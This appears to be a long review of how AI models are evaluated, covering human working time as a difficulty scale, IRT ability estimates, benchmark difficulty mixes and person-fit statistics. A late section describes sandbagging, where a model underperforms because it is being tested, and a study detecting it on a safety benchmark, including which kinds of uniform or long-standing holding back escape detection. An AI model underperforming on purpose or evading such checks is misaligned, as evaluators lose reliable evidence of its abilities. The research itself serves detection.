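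METR also found that human time can stop predicting success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the questions that took people longer seemed clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data were noisy, and the questions covered a narrow range of times.

METR estimated that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer through its screen than on software and reasoning tasks, so ten minutes of human work did not correspond to the same difficulty for models in both domains. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark of computer-use tasks, found that 76.3% of tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for models. But among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for models and 44.4% were hard. (The short-task percentages would fit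 a group of only nine tasks, so they may be imprecise.) *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that reading the screen and interacting with it make even short tasks difficult.

### A flatter relationship across the labor market

The strongest evidence against a general time scale comes from a study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), first released in April and revised in July. People with experience in the relevant occupation gave more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models to about 12,000 text-based work assignments. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

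A tenfold increase in raters' time estimate for an assignment lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, equivalent to a fall in the success rate from 60% to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 34%.

Both of these fits pool all the models, and pooling models of very different ability flattens the curve. METR's average slope for individual models is 0.6 per doubling of human working time, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. On the labor-market assignments, the curves for individual models were generally no steeper than the pooled one. The slopes in the two studies therefore differ more when each model has its own curve.

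Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between human working time and model success in 11 of the 22 job families. Differences in subject matter can't fully explain why their results differ from METR's, because the drop was only 0.29 even for computer and mathematical jobs, which are closest to METR's tasks.

Errors in the reported times may explain more of the difference than the researchers allow. They calculate that raters would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. A standard correction for measurement error gives a median factor of about 2.4, if the errors are unrelated to the true times. Errors of that size would be enough to shrink a drop of 1.08 to 0.27, given that the middle 80% of reported times, errors included, ran from half an hour to 25 hours.

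METR's comparison of expert estimates with measured times implies that the median estimate was off by a factor of about 2. Errors of that size would roughly halve the slope in the labor-market data, so the true drop might be about 0.5 per tenfold rise in working time. This calculation is rough, and the raters may have estimated better or worse than METR's experts. Even so, measured times might predict success noticeably better than reported ones.

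The assignments may also have left out much of what makes long work difficult. Each had to fit in about 150 words and contain all the necessary information, and the models could write at most 700 words. A rater who estimated two days for an assignment may have included time to gather information and consult colleagues, which the models did not have to do.

The table puts the relationships on a common scale. The third column gives the drop in log-odds per doubling of length, and the last gives what a 60% success rate would become if the length rose tenfold. I calculated the video figures from the published scores, assuming typical lengths of 1 and 45 minutes for Gemini's two groups of videos. CG-Bench is another video benchmark, for which METR considered only the parts of each video needed to answer the question.

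| Data | Measure of length | Drop in log-odds per doubling | Success after a tenfold rise, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average of individual models | Human working time | 0.60 | 17% |
| METR's tasks, models pooled | Human working time | 0.33 | 34% |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video length | 0.14 | 48% |
| Labor-market assignments, models pooled | Time reported by raters | 0.08 | 53% |
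| CG-Bench, GPT-4o mini | Length of relevant video | 0.03 | 57% |

When a curve is nearly flat, a small change in success rates moves the horizon a lot. The pooled curve for the labor-market assignments crosses 50% at about 100 hours. If success rates around that length were just 2.5 percentage points higher, the horizon would be more than 230 hours. This helps explain why the study's time horizons doubled every 2.7 months, while the best models' success on 1.5-hour assignments rose only from about 60% to just over 70% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

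### Two checks on a time scale

Human working time is a usable scale of task difficulty for models when the tasks come from one kind of work, the times come from comparable workers, and the data pass two checks.

The first check is whether models succeed clearly less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR's 2025 study sets a minimum drop of 0.25 in log-odds per doubling of human time, and leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models fall below that minimum. METR's software tasks pass easily. The labor-market assignments fall far short, though they might do better with measured times. When a benchmark fails this check, METR suggests reporting the percentage of tasks solved instead of a horizon.

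The second check is whether multiplying human time by the same factor adds about the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. METR's tasks fail this check between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty changes little with human time, despite the high R² for the whole set. A researcher can still compare models in this range by their estimated ability, or calculate horizons from a fitted curve instead of a straight line. But a small error in ability will produce a large error in any horizon in this range.

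Neither check is possible for tasks that take people more than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the set. Estimating a horizon of a week or a month therefore requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising with human time at the same rate, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why newly written, longer tasks should follow the same trend.

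## What mismatched orderings mean for the validity of scores

If a model answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly, that count is accurate no matter which questions are hard for models. But people usually infer more from a score, for example that the model has the skills of a person who scored 90, or that it can handle any easier question. A score is valid for a purpose if evidence supports the inference people want to draw from it. Only some common inferences require models and people to share a difficulty ordering.

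| Inference | Does it require a shared ordering? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the exam, so it has the skills of a person who passed | Yes | Evidence that the exam predicts the model's performance elsewhere |
| The model solves hard questions, so it will solve easy ones | Yes, if "easy" means easy for people | Success rates close to 100% at the easy end |
| The model is at the 90th percentile of people | Not for this exact set of questions, but yes for ability in general | The same conditions and scoring for both |
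| Model A is better than model B | Not with people | A stated mix of questions |

### What a pass implies

An exam can cover a profession with a few hundred questions because people's skills tend to be correlated. A medical student who correctly answers the questions that most classmates miss almost certainly knows the basics, so examiners can leave many basics out. Drawing the same inference about a model requires separate evidence.

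*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with students on 24 exams from 2019 to 2024. Half of the material came from an exam students take after their second year, and half from one they take after their fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.3% of the second-year questions and 98.4% of the fifth-year questions correctly. On the text-only questions, students averaged 71% in the second-year exam and 75% in the fifth-year exam.

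Question difficulty for models and for students correlated at only 0.32 on the second-year exam and 0.33 on the fifth-year exam. Many questions probably had tied or nearly tied difficulties for the models, which would lower these figures, but the hardest questions also show the mismatch. On the second-year exam, 128 text questions had a student success rate of 30% or less, and GPT-5.4 got 99.2% of them right. At least two of the leading models missed each of 93 questions, and students got 56% of those right. Only 12 questions were in both groups, compared with about four expected by chance, so the orderings are related, but weakly.

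Passing this exam is therefore good evidence of how well a model handles similar questions, but weaker evidence of how well it handles medical basics that the examiners left out. A shared difficulty ordering wouldn't be enough to make the evidence equally strong, because two groups could find the same written questions hard and still differ greatly at examining a patient.

The same data show how a percentile can mislead. On the second-year exam, Mistral Large 3 answered 94% of text questions correctly, compared with a student average of 71%, but only 46% of questions with images, compared with the students' 64%. Each comparison is accurate for its own set of questions, but neither gives a position among students that would hold on a test with a different share of images.

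Inferring success on easy questions from success on hard ones is risky even when the orderings match. Under the Rasch equation, a test taker with an ability of 2 solves items of difficulty 2 half the time but still gets about one in 20 easy items of difficulty −1 wrong.

### Scoring models on a human scale

A researcher can estimate a model's ability using item parameters already fitted to people's responses, instead of comparing percentages. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) did this with 88 eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international study of school achievement. Each of the 56 participating regions typically tested about 4,000 students from a random sample of schools, so the human population was well defined.

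The method, PATCH, uses the published item parameters to estimate a model's ability as the value that makes its answers most probable. Fang and colleagues used the 3PL for the 48 multiple-choice items, the 2PL for 30 open-ended items, and an extension that allows partial credit for the other 10. They tested four models that could read images, each with 11 slightly different versions of the instructions, and combined each model's 11 ability estimates.

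GPT-4 with Vision ranked above every region whether Fang and colleagues used the percentage of correct answers or IRT ability. Its lead over South Korea, the best region, was statistically significant by percentage (p < 0.01) but not by IRT ability (p = 0.24), and they conclude that the IRT analysis rules out superhuman performance. That conclusion is too strong, because a lead that isn't significant may still be real. But even a clear lead over the average Korean eighth grader wouldn't make a model superhuman, since many students are above average.

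PATCH assumes that the human item parameters also describe models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, but argue that a test validated on people is still a better basis for comparison than an unvalidated benchmark. The test also can't place a model that answers every item correctly, because the model's most probable ability is then infinite.

### One set of answers, two abilities

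Suppose a model gets items 1 and 2 right and items 3 and 4 wrong, and anchor items have already put both sets of parameters on one scale.

| Items | Model's answers | Parameters for people | Parameters for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Wrong | a = 0.5, b = −1 | a = 2, b = 1 |

Under the 2PL, the most probable ability is the value of θ that satisfies

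Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

where xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ(θ) is the chance of success on item i. Each right answer therefore counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

With the human parameters, the left side is 2 + 2 = 4, and the solution is θ = 1.70. With the model parameters, the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the solution is θ = −0.11. If people's abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same four answers put the model at the 96th percentile with the human parameters and at the 46th with the model parameters.

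Under the human parameters, the model solved two hard items that separate strong people from weak ones, and its failures on two easy items barely lower its score. Under the model parameters, the two items it solved are easy and have little effect on its score, while the two it failed have a large effect. If the model parameters are accurate, they will better predict which other items the model can solve, but comparing its score of −0.11 with people's abilities still depends on the anchors.

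Rasch ability estimates would not show this mismatch, because they depend only on the total score when everyone answers every item. If four items have difficulties of 1, 1, −1 and −1 for people and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for models, two right answers give an ability estimate of θ = 0 with either set of difficulties.

The pattern of answers would still be a warning. At θ = 0, the human difficulties give a 0.5% chance of solving only the two hard items and a 29% chance of solving only the two easy ones. A person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a test taker's answers are given their ability, can detect such cases. Evaluators who report Rasch abilities or total scores should therefore check the pattern of answers too.

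### Errors on questions that people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported strong evidence suggesting that a model's success on hard tasks was a poor guarantee of its success on easy ones. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text edits. For most tasks, they based difficulty on a feature such as the number of letters in an anagram, then adjusted it to match participants' estimates of how many people would fail.

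Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so the two orderings broadly agreed. But models also made errors on the easiest questions, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect at the easy end. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. A model's difficulty ordering can therefore match people's even when the model is unreliable on easy questions, because its success rate may rise too slowly as questions get easier.

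Single-try accuracy on easy questions is now much higher. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version in a family four times.

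| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These five models averaged about 97% on one try and 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, only about 60% of question families would pass. The actual figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated on a few questions, often the same ones for different models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

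This concentration would be expected if models share a difficulty ordering that differs from people's. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt one question from each of 315 candidate families. People did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models, tested on the families that passed later checks, did worst on vision (83%) and best on mathematics and symbols (98%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

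That correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 19 categories, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.85 to −0.25. More importantly, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so a set of ordinary questions might show a positive correlation, as the other studies of whole exams did.

The results also don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. People were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test, even after the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Each person tried each question once, and nobody attempted the other versions. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

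Leading models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly on one try, even though the questions were chosen for being troublesome. The improvement since 2024 is clearest on text. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, GPT-5 and o1-mini answered every question about short puzzle texts correctly, and many models outperformed people who couldn't easily reread the text. The 2024 study used different tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

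Models have improved less on vision. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its all-16 score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Users still can't assume that a model will answer a question correctly because it looks easy, especially if it includes a picture.

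### The case against giving models human tests

A more fundamental objection is that human tests may not measure the same thing in models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving models human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead.

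The argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They define a trait, write items that should reflect it, and use a sample of people to check how strongly each answer depends on the trait. The resulting scores have an established meaning only for the population that the sample came from. Without measurement invariance, the same scoring rules still produce a number for a model, but nobody can interpret it as they would a person's score.

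Most of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item test. Some items describe a trait and others its opposite, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The models often agreed with both. People average about zero on a measure of this tendency, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.6. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is not extreme enough to be statistically significant.

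Similar average scores are weak evidence that a model and humans have a similar trait, because a model that agrees with everything can still appear to have an ordinary personality. If it answers 4 on a five-point scale every time, the reversed items count as 2, so its average on a balanced test is 3, near the typical human score.

The researchers also gave the models a 60-item questionnaire designed to measure five traits. People's answers form five clusters, one for each trait. None of the three models produced those clusters, even when prompts assigned them different personas. A loading measures how strongly an answer depends on a trait, much as discrimination does in IRT. In the 2026 paper, an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to it but only 6% of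 the variation in GPT-4's.

The human loading in that last comparison reflects differences between 470 people, but the GPT-4 figure comes from 100 runs of one model, which may vary as little in personality as repeated runs do in ability. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable. The runs with personas avoid part of this problem, but they may measure how well a model acts out a description.

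### How far the objection applies to ability tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues include exams such as the SAT and the bar exam in their criticism, but the robot analogy is less convincing for these. A questionnaire answer is useful only as a sign of a trait, whereas correctly solving an equation is an achievement in itself, and anyone can check the solution without a theory of what happens inside the test taker. Agreeing with everything would also usually lower an exam score instead of producing a plausible one.

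The objection still applies when someone generalizes from the questions a model has solved. Someone who says that a model has an eighth grader's skill in algebra is predicting how it will do on other algebra questions, and the human item parameters justify that prediction only if they also hold for models. The weak correlations on the German medical exams suggest that they often don't hold exactly, so it is useful to ask how large the departures are and whether they change the conclusion.

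Invariance may hold for part of a test. In the DIF study of chatbots and students, logistic regression flagged 10 of 22 chemistry items and 10 of 40 university entrance exam items for DIF. An analyst can score people and models on the unflagged items alone, or keep all the items and give the flagged ones separate parameters for models. If both approaches give a model about the same ability estimate as the human parameters do, the mismatch has little effect on that score.

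This repair has limits. DIF methods can't detect a shift that affects every item equally, and the dependence between models makes it hard to estimate separate parameters precisely. Dropping items can also change what the test measures. If most of the flagged chemistry items involve diagrams, dropping them leaves something closer to a test of chemistry without diagrams.

Some uses of test scores don't require the test to measure a human trait. A company choosing between two models wants to know which will make fewer errors on its own work. It can check whether models that score higher on a test have also done better on that work, whatever the test measures. The demand ratings described earlier, for example, predicted models' successes on new tasks without any human test takers.

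Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models. They cite research in which image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking when researchers rebuilt the test, although the accuracy figures changed. But they point out that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial language models don't meet that condition, and neither do people. A correlation between test scores and useful work should therefore be rechecked for each new generation of models.

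### How the mix of difficulties shapes a score

A comparison between two models needs no human ordering, but it does depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a benchmark score as

S = (1/n) × Σ s(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the difficulty of item i, rescaled from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and s(z) is the model's success rate at difficulty z. The score is the average of these success rates, weighted by the number of items at each difficulty.

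Suppose model A solves all easy items and 40% of hard ones, while model B solves 80% of easy items and 70% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 80% easy items, A leads by 88% to 78%. With 20% easy items, B leads by 72% to 52%. Neither ranking is wrong, because each applies to uses with a different mix of easy and hard items.

Sun and colleagues derive a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of item difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. Let W be the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the one the evaluator wants. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the desired mix by at most L × W, so a model that leads by more than L × W on the desired mix also leads on the benchmark.

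They compared the item difficulties in 25 benchmarks with an even spread, which they recommend when an evaluator has no reason to favor any part of the scale. Ten benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10, including the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 at 0.164. If one model leads another by 25 percentage points on the easiest items and trails by 25 on the hardest, with a steady change in between, L is 0.5. The two models would tie on an even spread, but one could lead by as much as 8 points on MATH-500.

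A benchmark can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with no items. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the widest gap covered 22% of the difficulty scale. A model could improve greatly within that range without raising its score. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 10%, including HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items.

These figures depend on how difficulty is scaled. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' answers, using 12 models for most benchmarks, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. One extremely hard item can therefore push the others toward the easy end, and a difficulty of 0.5 on one benchmark may not match 0.5 on another. An even spread on this scale is a reasonable default, but it has no special connection to the work people want models to do.

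A mismatch between human and model orderings makes the mix of easy and hard questions harder to control. A test developer may balance the mix by how many students solve each question, but in the German medical exams, questions that most students miss can be easy for leading models. A test balanced for people could then consist almost entirely of items that are easy for models, with the few hard ones scattered across the human difficulty range.

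### What to report with a score

An evaluator should first state the claim that the score has to support. "Model A beat model B on these questions" requires the results and a margin of error, whereas "Model A is as capable as a licensed doctor" requires evidence of invariance and evidence from outside the exam. If the score is an IRT ability estimate, the evaluator should say whether the item parameters came from human or model answers, and how much the estimate changes with parameters from the other group.

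Evaluators should report the overall score alongside scores for separate ranges of difficulty, sorting the items once by difficulty for people and once by difficulty for models. Estimating the models' ordering from models other than the one being scored helps, because a model will always look weak on a set of questions it has already failed. Evaluators should also describe the mix of difficulties in the test and show whether the ranking of the models changes under a mix closer to the intended use. To support claims about reliability, they should repeat easy questions and report the share that the model gets right every time.

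On the second-year German medical exam, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 99.5% on the text questions and students scored 71%. On the text questions that students found hardest, GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% and students 22%. On those that at least two leading models missed, the scores were 85% and 56%, and on questions with images, 92% and 64%. A hospital that wants help reading scans would learn more from the image-question scores than from the overall score.

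## Telling inability from poor elicitation

Suppose a model solves the hardest algebra questions on a test but fails several easy ones. It may lack a skill that the easy questions need. The evaluator may have set up the test badly, for example by cutting off long answers. Or the model may have sandbagged, meaning it performed below its real ability because it was being tested. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. When elicitation is poor, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

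The total score can't distinguish inability from poor elicitation, but the pattern of right and wrong answers can show where to investigate. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual that pattern is.

### The l_z statistic

One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z:

l_z = Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)), with wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

As before, xᵢ is the score on item i (1 or 0) and Pᵢ is the chance of success at the test taker's ability. Under the Rasch equation, the weight wᵢ is θ − bᵢ, which is positive for items that should be easy for this test taker and negative for those that should be hard. Failing an easy item and passing a hard one therefore both lower l_z.

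This example has a test taker of ability 0 and four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The last two columns show what each item adds to the formula's numerator.

| Difficulty | Chance of success | Weight | Passes only the two easy items | Passes only the two hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
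| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 | −5.0 |

The denominator is 1.11 in both cases, so l_z is about +0.9 for passing the easy items and −4.5 for passing the hard ones. Both patterns have a total score of 2 and a Rasch ability estimate of 0. The separate terms also show which answers caused the misfit, in this case mostly those on the easiest and hardest items.

On a long test, l_z roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the standard cutoff of −1.645, which should flag 5% of ordinary test takers. Four items are too few for this approximation. A normal distribution would produce a value of −4.5 or lower about four times in a million, but the actual chance of passing only the two hard items is about one in a thousand.

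Even on long tests, l_z flags too few people, because analysts have to estimate ability from the same answers they are checking. Fitting the estimate to those answers makes them look less surprising. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simple correction that subtracts this effect from the variance. The correction is zero in the four-item example, because the items are symmetrical around the test taker's ability. But on a test with 30 items of difficulty −1 and 10 of difficulty 1, it lowers the variance by a quarter for someone of ability 0. Without the correction, the 5% cutoff would flag only about 3% of such people.

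A very low value doesn't show what caused the misfit. In a mathematics test, the cause can be guessing, cheating or a different approach to the questions, as Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017) note in *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*.

### Odd for a person, ordinary for a model

The value of l_z depends on whether the item difficulties come from people or from models. Suppose the four difficulties above came from people, and the order is reversed for models, with difficulties of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A model that passes only the two items that are hard for people has an l_z of −4.5 with the human difficulties, which would be very unusual for a person, but +0.9 with the model difficulties, which is typical for a model.

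Misfit on the human scale is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with a particular model. It is more useful for finding items to retry, which are those the model failed but a person of similar ability would have passed. Misfit on a scale fitted to other models is better evidence about the model itself, because it means the model's answers are unusual even among models.

However, the model-based scale can hide a fault that affects every model in the pool. If the test software garbles the diagrams for all of them, they will all fail the diagram items, so the fitted difficulties for those items will be high and the failures will look normal. Human difficulties can expose this kind of fault, so it makes sense to calculate l_z with both sets of difficulties.

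*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows how misfit can disappear when the scale changes. A model answered 14 questionnaire items while playing various people. Its answers to 12 of the items were much more predictable than the scale fitted to humans implied. When the researchers refitted the scale to the model's own answers, this predictability appeared as a wider spread of item difficulties rather than as misfit.

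The test taker under suspicion can also distort the scale. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, note that analysts usually estimate item parameters from data that include the misfitting test takers, which makes those test takers look more normal. In a simulation that Chen, Liu and Liu cite, raising the share of careless test takers from 10% to 30% cut the detection rate of the corrected l_z from 96% to 76%. An evaluator with a small pool of models should at least leave out the model being examined and its close relatives when estimating the difficulties.

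### Using misfit to detect chatbot answers

Education researchers have used human-based misfit to catch students who copy answers from a chatbot. Sorenson and Hanson (2024), in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, compared ChatGPT's answers with students' on 20 university exams. One of their measures was outfit, which divides the gap between each answer and its expected value by the answer's standard deviation, then squares and averages the results. Outfit should be about 1 when the answers fit the model. In the four-item example, it is 0.25 for passing only the easy items and 5.1 for passing only the hard ones.

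Outfit statistics and average scores did not separate ChatGPT from the students well at first. The researchers then fixed the ability scale using the questions that most students got right, and refitted the rest. After that, ChatGPT stood out much more clearly, presumably because it did worse on those questions than its results on the others suggested. According to a Florida State University news release, ChatGPT sometimes missed every easier question and got every hard one right.

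With the threshold set to catch every ChatGPT run, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the exams. That would still be a serious problem. In a class of 300 where six people used ChatGPT, a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 29 innocent students along with the six.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the chemistry test and entrance exam that Zeinfeld and colleagues later used for their DIF study. They ran each chatbot 20 times and calculated four person-fit statistics that don't require fitting an IRT equation. The simplest, G, counts the pairs of items in which a test taker passes the harder item and fails the easier one. In the four-item example, G is 0 for a test taker who passes only the two easy items and 4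 for one who passes only the two hard items.

When chatbot runs made up 5% of the data, all four statistics were significantly higher for each chatbot than for people on both tests. The p-values are too small because the repeated runs are not independent. A significant difference between groups also doesn't show how many individual runs a teacher could catch.

Most of the differences disappeared when chatbot runs made up 25% of the data. One reason is that these statistics use the order of difficulty in the combined data, so a large group of chatbots helps define what counts as normal. Another is that the researchers reached 25% by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60, which made any difference harder to detect. The chatbots also differed significantly from one another on most of the statistics, so there was no single chatbot pattern to detect.

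These chatbots did not fit the human scale even though nobody had asked them to underperform, so an evaluator can't take the same kind of misfit as a sign of sandbagging. Strong models may also stop showing this misfit on ordinary exams, because a model that answers every question correctly has no unusual pattern of failures.

### Auditing safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for models that behave differently when they are being tested. They applied it to 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark that rewards models for refusing harmful requests. They took the item parameters from their large pool of models, using the priors that had made the discriminations more consistent between halves of the pool. No people answered these items, so the scale has no human difficulty ordering. A "hard" item is one that only the strictest models refuse.

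The researchers instructed models to change their behavior on some or all test items, and they call both cases sandbagging. However, the instructions made the models more cautious than usual, which raised their scores on this benchmark. The experiment therefore tests whether l_z can detect unrepresentative behavior. A model that hides a skill would lower its score instead, and l_z might detect that at a different rate.

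The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87, a cutoff that 10% of the 171 unaltered models also fell below. (A normal distribution would put this cutoff at −1.28. The narrower spread is what one would expect when ability is an estimate.)

l_z flagged 28 of 31 runs when the change affected only one category of items, and 29 of 30 when it affected only items containing a particular phrase. The rate was between 80% and 100% for every version of the instructions. But l_z flagged only 11 of 31 runs (35%) when the change affected every item.

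l_z does not detect uniform changes because it measures how well a response pattern fits the test taker's estimated ability. A model that becomes stricter on all items looks like any other strict model. Similarly, a strong model that consistently imitated a weak one would receive a low ability estimate and a normal l_z.

To catch uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each run's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. Uniform changes moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, while selective ones moved it by 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, but it also makes falsely flagging an ordinary model more likely.

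An earlier estimate helps only if the model was behaving normally at the time. A model that had always held back would show no change, and a new model has no earlier estimate. The researchers warn that models acting on an instruction are probably easier to catch than models trained to vary their behavior. A clean result is therefore only modestly reassuring, though a flagged model is worth testing again.

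### Checking the failures first

Some failures need no retest because the model's answer was right or it never gave an answer. Kelly and colleagues found that 95% of the failed attempts on their easy questions were wrong answers. Most of the rest were refusals or answers that hit the length limit, which were rare overall but mattered for some models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused on 1.6% of attempts. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its chance of getting all 16 attempts at a question family right from 63.0% to 67.4%.

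A scorer can also reject a sensible answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, where models rerun the code behind published research. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated the correct value, 0.4929241, in three different agent setups, but each time it submitted 0.493, the rounded figure from a chart. It failed because of the form of its answer, which a total score would not show.

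Ambiguous instructions can make a stronger model fail a task that a weaker one passes. In a programming task described in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special network addresses, as Python programmers conventionally do. Llama 3.3 70B passed because it followed the prompt literally and went through every address.

### The retest

If the failures survive this check, the evaluator can retest the flagged items under better conditions:

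1. List the failed items that the model should have passed, using the human and model difficulties separately.
2. Choose control items on which the model's results were as expected, matched to the flagged items as closely as possible in subject, format and length.
3. Run both sets several times under the original conditions.
4. Change one condition at a time, such as the format, tools, number of attempts, reasoning budget or prompt, and run both sets again.
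5. Compare the improvement on the flagged items with the improvement on the controls.

Step 3 is necessary because the flagged items all started as failures. A model with an 80% chance of solving an item will sometimes fail by bad luck and then succeed on the next try. Without a rerun, the evaluator would credit that success to the new conditions.

Suppose the repeated runs give these invented results:

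| Items | Original conditions | New conditions | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Controls | 50% | 60% | 0.4 |

The new conditions improve performance on both sets, but by 2.4 units more on the flagged items, so the original conditions hindered the model more on those items. If both sets had gained 2.8 units, the new conditions would have made the model better in general without explaining the odd pattern. Rewording experiments on DIF items use the same logic, but they compare people with models rather than two sets of items for one model.

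An evaluator who tries dozens of prompts may find one that suits the flagged items by chance. It is safer to choose the prompt on half of the flagged items and measure the gain on the other half.

### What each change can reveal

Repeated attempts distinguish questions a model consistently fails from those it sometimes solves. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the models' average shortfall on the all-16 measure came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes solved.

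Consistent failure on one item doesn't mean that a model lacks the whole skill. In 61% to 85% of the question families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one of the four versions and solved the other three every time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found similarly narrow faults in school word problems. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed one problem when it involved 35 × 43. Testing that problem with other numbers could show whether the model has trouble with multiplication or only with that product.

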